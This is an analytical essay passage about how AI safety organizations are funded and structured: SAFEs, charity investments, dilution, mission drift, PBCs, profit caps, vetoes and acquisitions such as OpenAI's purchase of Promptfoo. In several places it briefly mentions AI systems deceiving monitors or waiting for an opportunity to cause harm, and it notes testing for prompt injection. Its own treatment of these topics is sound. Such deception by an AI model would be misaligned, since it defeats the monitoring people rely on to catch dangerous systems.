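Petersson accepts that growth can damage a company's mission. Fast hiring makes it hard to employ only people who share the founders' goals, and raising more money means giving votes to investors who put profit first. He still thinks founders should take the risk. He defines impact as magnitude × direction, and believes some people in AI safety worry so much about direction that they never build anything large.

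The formula also gives a reason for caution, because a larger magnitude makes the damage worse if direction turns negative. A three-person company that strays from its safety goals does little harm, but a large one might speed up dangerous AI development or persuade businesses to trust a bad safety tool.

### How a charity can buy shares

Charities can also make mission-driven investments in companies. They don't owe their backers a profit, and any gains pay for more charitable work.

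US tax law gives private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one person or family, a specific way to do this. A program-related investment can be a loan or a purchase of shares. It has to meet three conditions:

- Its main purpose is charitable.
- Earning income or making a capital gain is not a significant purpose.
- It does not pay for lobbying or election campaigns.

The investment counts toward the amount a foundation must distribute each year, as a grant would. It may make a profit, but tax officials consider whether investors seeking only profit would have accepted the same terms. A small company that sells tests for a neglected danger, and that venture funds have turned down, is a fairly good candidate. An oversubscribed seed round is harder to justify, because the company could have got the money elsewhere. A foundation can still buy shares in such a round as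 an ordinary investment from its endowment, but that purchase doesn't count toward its required distributions.

Public charities, which raise money from many donors, face different rules. They still have to serve a charitable purpose and avoid enriching insiders. A charity that lets regrantors direct its money could use a SAFE in the following way:

1. A donor gives the charity $100,000. At the 37 percent tax rate used earlier, this costs the donor $63,000 after tax.
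2. A regrantor recommends a safety company, and the charity checks that paying for its work serves the charity's purpose.
3. The charity, not the donor or the regrantor, signs a SAFE with a $10 million cap and becomes entitled to at least 1 percent of the company.
4. The company raises seed, Series A and Series B rounds with the median dilution in Walker's table. The charity's 1 percent falls to about 0.59 percent.
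5. If someone then buys the company for $500 million, the charity receives about $3 million and can spend it on new grants.

If the company fails, the charity loses its investment but will still have paid for whatever safety work the company did. A regrantor who personally owned shares would have a conflict of interest, because the charity's money could make those shares more valuable. Managing such cases takes legal work, which was part of the reason the LTFF closed.

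A stake would have let Luthien's early donors share in any later profit, but a nonprofit had none to sell them.

### Deciding after six months

Hobbhahn proposes six months of funding that later becomes either shares or a donation, which would let a funder pay before anyone knows which legal form is right. For example, two people earning $220,000 a year each would need $220,000 for the six months. Under a SAFE with a $10 million valuation cap, the funder would get at least 2.2 percent of the company if the pair formed one, or no shares if they chose a nonprofit.

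A profit-seeking fund would find these terms expensive. If it backed ten such teams and five formed companies, it would have spent $2.2 million on five stakes of 2.2 percent. That is $440,000 per stake, the same as investing only in companies at a $20 million cap. To make up for the five donations, it would need 4.4 percent of each company, which means lowering the cap to $5 million. Founders already confident they wanted a company would then have good reason to raise money elsewhere, leaving the fund with the less commercial teams.

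A donor wouldn't need to recover the five donations, so the arrangement suits a charity better. The team would still need somewhere to keep the money during the six months, such as with a fiscal sponsor. But if the team later formed a company, someone would have to settle who owned the work and what the company would pay for it.

The contract would also have to cover founders who change their minds. Apollo spent more than two years under a fiscal sponsor before it converted into a company. If its first money had become a donation after six months, the donor would have had no claim on that company. A longer-lasting agreement could restore the right to shares if the nonprofit moved its main project into a company within, say, five years. The founders should probably make the original choice rather than the funder, because a funder who wants shares may wrongly conclude that the project is a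 business.

Six months may be too short. Luthien's founders took about a year to move from a nonprofit to a company, and Dhyani changed course again a few months later. But a team that learns in six months that nobody will pay for its work avoids a conversion and a difficult conversation with investors.

### When ordinary funds lead the next round

A mission-driven seed investor has the most influence before it signs the deal. It can choose founders who care about safety, ask for mission seats on the board and accept a slower growth plan. Its influence usually shrinks once larger funds invest.

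Suppose mission-driven investors buy 18 percent of a company in its seed round, then ordinary funds lead a median Series A and Series B. After the Series B, the seed investors own 13 percent of the company, the Series A investors about 16 percent, and the Series B investors 12 percent. Many vetoes belong to investors as a group. If a majority of the investors' shares can approve a sale, the seed investors hold 32 percent of those shares and can't block it alone.

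These funders could avoid dilution by buying part of each new round. Keeping an 18 percent stake would cost them about $2.6 million in the median Series A and $4.5 million in the median Series B. Small funds may not be able to afford that much for one company. SAIF's standard check, for example, is $100,000.

Becoming a PBC adds little protection against new investors. If the Fulcrum Research founder's anecdote about two companies' seed investors is typical, founders can choose to be a PBC without losing investors, but perhaps only because investors don't expect it to restrict them much. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture firm, observes that acting on a mission is straightforward when it is also profitable. A safety company's protections are tested when a large customer or buyer wants something that conflicts with its mission.

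Founder control can last longer than a seed investor's influence. Luthien's conversion post describes founder shares with seven votes each. If all other shares have one vote, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than one-eighth of the company. After the five median rounds in Walker's table, they would own about 49 percent of the company and have 87 percent of the votes. A new investor could require the founders to give up the extra votes as a condition of investing, but founders with other offers could refuse.

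Luthien's charter also allows a separate "Mission Guardian Entity," meant to resemble the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to elect a director. Luthien's founders put off filling the seat and set no deadline. Both founders signed pledges to the mission, but one has since stopped running the company. The company's account of the extra votes doesn't cover what happens to them when a founder leaves.

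## Do investors pull a safety agenda off course more than grantmakers do?

Luthien's and Apollo's founders added legal protections because they expected investors to put pressure on their work. Donors do this too, and people in AI safety disagree about whether investors or donors do more to push an agenda off course.

A careers adviser who often hears this question tells founders that they can start a company but should try a nonprofit first. Donors usually want to improve the world, so a nonprofit drifts toward its donors' opinion of what would help. A company's customers usually want to solve their own problems soon, and few will pay to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. A company may raise far more money and move faster, but that doesn't help if it moves in the wrong direction. The adviser makes an exception for founders whose research is expensive and whose few possible donors have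 already said no.

A reader who had worked at private companies and with nonprofit boards and funders agreed about the incentives but thought the adviser had left out the role of feedback. Nonprofit staff do things that they hope matter and that sound good to funders, who check on them perhaps once a year, whereas a business learns quickly whether anyone wants its product. In the reader's experience, the most common result of starting a nonprofit is no effect on the problem.

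The adviser replied that sales show whether a product helps customers, not whether it makes AI safer. The reader answered that a test for dangerous autonomy in AI agents achieves nothing if no AI developer adopts it, so selling the test is a large part of making it useful. The adviser accepted that profit and impact are more closely linked for some companies, but warned that developers might adopt a test that measures nothing related to catastrophic risk. Its makers would then wrongly think they were making progress.

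Sales are good evidence that people use a safety tool but poor evidence that it would catch a dangerous model. Grants aren't good evidence of either kind of success.

The exchange was also more about customers than investors. A nonprofit can get feedback from customers without selling shares to investors, who add a demand for rapid growth. Apollo charged for evaluations, and the nonprofit Manifund mostly supports itself with a 5 percent fee on the donations it handles.

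### Which work has the right buyers?

Manifund's question about whether the people who benefit can pay is a good start. Founders also need to ask whether the buyer would notice if the product failed to make AI safer.

| Work | Who might pay | Would the buyer notice a safety failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | Businesses that use agents | Often for accidents, rarely for deliberate deception |
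| Security testing | AI developers and their business customers | Often, once attackers find what the tests missed |
| Shared offices, job boards and funding platforms | Other safety organizations | They would notice bad service, but not whether the work it supports is useful |
| Training for new researchers | Students or future employers | Partly, from how well graduates do their jobs |
| Public assessments of AI developers | Donors, governments or the developers | A developer may prefer a report that misses problems |
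| Alignment theory | Donors | There is no ordinary buyer |
| Policy research and advocacy | Donors, and governments for some advice | Rarely, because many things affect policy |

Manifund's staff and Hobbhahn think basic research and advocacy fit nonprofits better than companies, and Manifund's staff think the same of watchdog work. Cases between these and clearly commercial work are harder to judge.

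One founder of a safety startup compares AI safety to preventing credit card fraud. A payment passes through several companies, and each can stop a fraudulent one. A request to an AI application likewise passes through filters, routing software and monitoring tools as well as the developer's own safeguards, so safety companies could add checks at many points. This is a good argument for more than one layer of protection. But companies can find out that their fraud checks failed because the loss appears on somebody's account, while an AI system that is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm leaves no such record.

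The founder's argument about regulation is more persuasive. Once businesses can buy a safety product, a government can require them to use it. This works even if customers don't care about catastrophic risk, and it gives a company a reason to turn a research prototype into something that works in thousands of offices. But someone other than the customer has to decide what counts as adequate protection.

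*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay from the consulting company AE Studio, suggests that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment should choose a smaller problem and use their customers' reactions as a guide. It acknowledges that this ties the work to society's beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. It also acknowledges the concern that products built for current models will fail on stronger ones, but suggests that developers could often detect the failure and use it as evidence. However, they might not be able to detect deception by a capable model.

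AE Studio was looking for consultants and startup investors when it published the essay, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But in *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn, who also runs a company, calls such products "an actively bad idea" if market incentives are not close enough to the goal of reducing extreme risk.

### What donors reward

Donors rarely use what they fund. They judge proposals, publications and people, and have to guess what will matter several years later. Manifund's staff say they would rather charge fees than persuade "some overworked new grad" at Coefficient Giving to estimate their value.

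Researchers can respond by choosing topics that make good conference papers, hiring more people than they need, or describing ordinary work in fashionable terms. The research may still be honest and competent. But if nobody uses it and the donors remain interested, a team can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out.

Conjecture tried to make its research clearer to funders, and Timaeus merged into a larger organization. Both are milder examples of this pressure, and no funder had to ask for either change.

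The small number of donors makes their mistakes more serious. Suppose five funders each have a 50 percent chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal. The chance that all five reject it is about 3 percent if they decide independently, but 50 percent if four of them copy the largest. AI safety funding is somewhere in between, because Coefficient Giving's decisions matter a great deal even when other funders decide independently. SFF's preference for projects with one enthusiastic evaluator helps unusual proposals a little.

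Venture investors copy one another too. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an article on company law, that when an existing investor hesitates to put in more money, other investors may take it as a bad sign. A founder can approach many more venture funds than AI safety grantmakers, but the larger number helps less if the funds all want to invest in the same fashionable kind of product. AE Studio's writers hope startup funding will support neglected ideas but acknowledge it might instead produce many companies with the same few ideas.

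The adviser's ranking is probably right in one important respect. A donor who learns that a project isn't reducing risk has a reason to stop funding it, whereas an investor has a reason to put in more money if sales are growing. But this advantage depends on the donor finding out, and donors often have little evidence about whether a project reduces risk.

### Wasting money and doing harm

A nonprofit that fails usually wastes money and a few years of its staff's time. The adviser thinks a company can do more harm, and guesses that the typical for-profit AI safety organization slightly increases the danger from AI.

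Another participant in these debates thinks most startups are good for the world, and that the harmful ones are mainly those trying to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But people who worry about AI risk expect those technologies sooner than most investors do. If people with this worry look for the business where their unusual beliefs are most valuable, they may choose the work they think is most dangerous. This would explain why a safety company might drift into harmful work, not just irrelevant work.

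Supporters of safety startups reply that the AI industry is already too large for one startup's shift to capability work to make much difference to its progress. By some estimates, safety work receives about $1 for every $250 spent on making AI more capable. If a tenth of the safety money moved to capability work, capability spending would rise by only 0.04 percent, but the field would lose a tenth of its safety work. For most companies, then, the main harm from drift would be the lost safety work.

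Averages are less useful for the few organizations that become very large. Anthropic began with an explicit focus on safety and now builds some of the most capable models. Its founders can argue that this gives them influence over the industry, but it also adds to the competition that worries their critics. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged donations and went through a similar change, so starting on donations did not prevent it.

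AE Studio's staff surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70 percent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. This suggests that many of them accept some of the same risk as company founders. But the survey measured opinions rather than harm, and the respondents had an interest in being free to do such work.

Defenders of companies also say that a failed business closes publicly, while a failed nonprofit may continue unnoticed. This is true of a business that can't sell its product, but a company with excellent sales will stay open even if its safety tool is ineffective.

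### Why comparing companies with nonprofits can mislead

Counting how many organizations of each kind drifted from their safety agenda wouldn't settle the question, because founders choose their funding partly according to their agenda. Timaeus had no customers for its mathematics, while Irregular had several before it announced its investors. Any difference in drift between them could come from the funding, the work or the founders themselves.

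Suppose there are 100 new safety organizations, half with something to sell and half doing theory. Suppose also that 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second will drift from their safety agendas, regardless of who funds them.

| | Sold shares | Took grants |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with something to sell | 40 | 10 |
| Organizations doing theory | 5 | 45 |
| Expected number that drift | 16.5 of 45 | 8.5 of 55 |
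| Share that drift | 37% | 15% |

In this example, the companies drift more than twice as often, even though the source of money has no effect. The bias could also run the other way. If mission-driven investors choose unusually committed founders, their companies may stay on course for reasons that have little to do with shares.

Following one organization over time removes some of these differences. Apollo had the same chief executive and many of the same interests before and after its seed round. But someone comparing the two periods could wrongly blame its investors for the monitoring product, which its leaders had chosen before they announced the round.

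A more convincing study would follow teams with similar agendas that all sought venture funding, and compare those that raised it with those that narrowly failed and continued on grants. It would need dozens of teams, and records of how staff spent their time, because publications leave out most product work. Ideally, the people judging whether each team had drifted from its agenda would not know how it was funded.

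Conjecture, Goodfire, Timaeus, METR, Irregular, Apollo, Elicit and Luthien are only eight cases, and few of them are alike. They can show how drift happens and rule out some simple explanations, but they can't show how often investors cause it. Weiss similarly declines to generalize from OpenAI and Anthropic, because with only two companies nobody can separate the effect of their legal structures from everything else that is unusual about them.

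### What legal protections can do

Weiss therefore examines whether legal structures designed to put the public interest above profit would work in principle. The main ones give control to people with no financial stake, limit investors' profits, or use a special legal form such as the public benefit corporation. Weiss thinks that each can help in the right circumstances but that none does so reliably.

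#### Control without money

A board majority doesn't help much if the company is about to run out of cash. Venture investors usually pay in stages, so they can ask for changes before each new round. A large technology company that supplies computing power can also ask for changes, and so can a founder the company can't replace.

Weiss gives an example of a company controlled by someone who cares only about the public good. The company can add a safety feature that raises its product's value to society by 10 units. But its only investor wants to release the product immediately, without the feature, and threatens to let the company close otherwise, an outcome with a value of zero.

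| Product's value without the feature | With the feature | Result without the threat | Result with the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Safer release (5) | Company closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Safer release (15) | Less safe release (5) | 10 |

In the last case the controller gives in because a less safe product is still better than none. Only the investor has to be greedy or dishonest for this to happen. Reserving more board seats to protect the mission wouldn't change the result, but a second source of money would.

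Grants also come in stages, so a nonprofit with three months of runway is in a similar position. But a safety donor has little reason to demand a less safe product. The donor might still mistakenly insist on a worse research project, and the director might accept it to keep the organization running.

OpenAI's board had full formal control when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft offered him a job, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats.

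Independent directors may also make worse decisions, because founders usually understand their technology better and a director who distrusts them may block something harmless. Weiss thinks outsiders are most useful when the technology is easy to understand but its effects on society are not. That is a problem for safety startups, whose directors may have to judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model.

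#### Limits on profit

A profit cap is meant to make investors less willing to risk public safety for a larger return. It can instead make them oppose a safety measure that is also good for business.

Suppose two investors each own half of a company that they expect to sell for $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. Without a cap on payments, the feature raises each investor's expected payment from $50 million to $52.5 million. An investor whose payment is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the price rises and loses $5 million if it falls, so the expected payment drops to $47.5 million. A $500 million cap would have no effect, and an investor with a $5 million cap wouldn't care about the feature because they would receive $5 million either way.

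Venture funds would find a meaningful cap on returns very hard to accept. To triple its backers' money, the $100 million fund in the earlier example needed about $250 million from its one big success, or 63 times the $4 million it had invested. OpenAI's first investors had a cap of 100 times their money, which wouldn't have affected that fund. A cap of 20 times would have limited the payment to $80 million and left the fund with about $129 million in total, far below the $300 million it wanted.

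Caps on returns also have little effect on investors who want something other than profit. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent put financial goals above strategic ones such as early access to technology. During part of 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide. That figure includes other investors' contributions to those deals. A few enormous deals probably make up much of it, so it is weak evidence about a typical safety startup's seed round.

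#### What a charter can enforce

PBC directors are hard to sue whichever way they decide. Delaware law protects their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A director who seriously considers the public benefit can therefore accept a harmful deal with about as little legal risk as refusing it. Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which shareholders sued to enforce a PBC's mission.

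Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom, because courts rarely overrule a decision that the directors can defend as good for the business. Venture investors also avoid suing founders because other founders might then refuse their money.

Specific vetoes are more useful than a general promise to balance interests. Delaware now expressly allows a company to sign a contract with shareholders that requires someone's consent before the company takes certain actions. A charity that owned 1 percent of a safety startup could, for example, have a veto over these decisions:

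- Selling the company
- Giving one AI developer exclusive rights to its technology
- Closing its safety research program
- Changing the public benefit named in its charter

The founders would need to agree to the list while they could still choose among investors. Courts haven't decided the limits of such contracts, and directors can't use one to avoid their legal duties.

Weiss warns that unusual structures can put investors off, because investors compare dozens of companies for each one they choose. From 2013 to 2019, Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) received 707 investments, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. The low number may reflect how few founders chose the form. It also predates the current AI industry, where Manifund's staff say companies usually choose to be PBCs. A veto over selling the company would probably worry investors more than PBC status,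 since a sale is one of the main ways they get paid.

OpenAI and Anthropic could ask for better terms than most startups because investors badly wanted to fund them. Anthropic's early rounds were 10 to 20 times the usual size, and it was able to create a trust with power over its board. OpenAI needed far more money as it grew, and its investors reportedly pushed for a more conventional structure. It turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation in late 2025. A startup raising $4 million has less bargaining power than either company had, but it needs much less money and can more easily replace an investor who objects.

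### When a larger company buys the startup

A sale can change who controls a safety company's work in a day. The security company Promptfoo is a recent example. It began in 2024 as a free tool for testing how AI models respond to prompts and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Customers use it to look for problems such as leaked data, unsafe actions by AI agents, and hidden instructions that make a model misbehave.

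On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and run AI agents, and to keep developing the free version of Promptfoo.

Promptfoo had grown quickly with money from the venture firms Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had 23 employees and 130,000 active users a month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies relied on the product. They said OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on the models themselves, and promised that Promptfoo would continue to support other companies' models.

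Promptfoo was still available three months later. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) told developers that it was closing its own testing service, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Developers can run Promptfoo on their own computers and choose which company's model to test. The change probably brought more users to Promptfoo, which OpenAI had agreed to buy.

Promptfoo's independence is in question. Customers use it to test OpenAI's models, among others, and OpenAI now has a say in which weaknesses the tool looks for and how quickly it adds support for competitors. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make its own models look good. No evidence shows that it has used Promptfoo to do so, but three months is too short to judge whether the promise about other models will be kept.

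The sale was a smaller departure from Promptfoo's original purpose than it would have been for an organization like METR. Webster and D'Angelo started Promptfoo to help developers test and release AI applications, not to be a public watchdog. They said security risks were the biggest obstacle to testing and releasing these applications in large businesses. Their tool can prevent harm, but like Apollo's Watcher, it may also speed up businesses' use of AI.

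A large AI company can also get a startup's staff and technology without buying the startup. It hires the employees and pays to license the technology, and the startup uses the fee to repay its investors. In 2024, Amazon made this kind of deal with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection. None of the three startups was a safety testing company, but the method would work on one. A veto that covers only a sale of the company might not apply, because the startup still legally exists. A safety startup's founders would need a veto that also covered major licenses, and even that couldn't stop their researchers from accepting other jobs.

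Such purchases may become more common. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 mergers and acquisitions it tracked in 2025, up from eight the year before. Publishing the code gives users some protection. If OpenAI neglected the free version of Promptfoo, other developers could copy the existing code and maintain it, although they would have to find their own funding.
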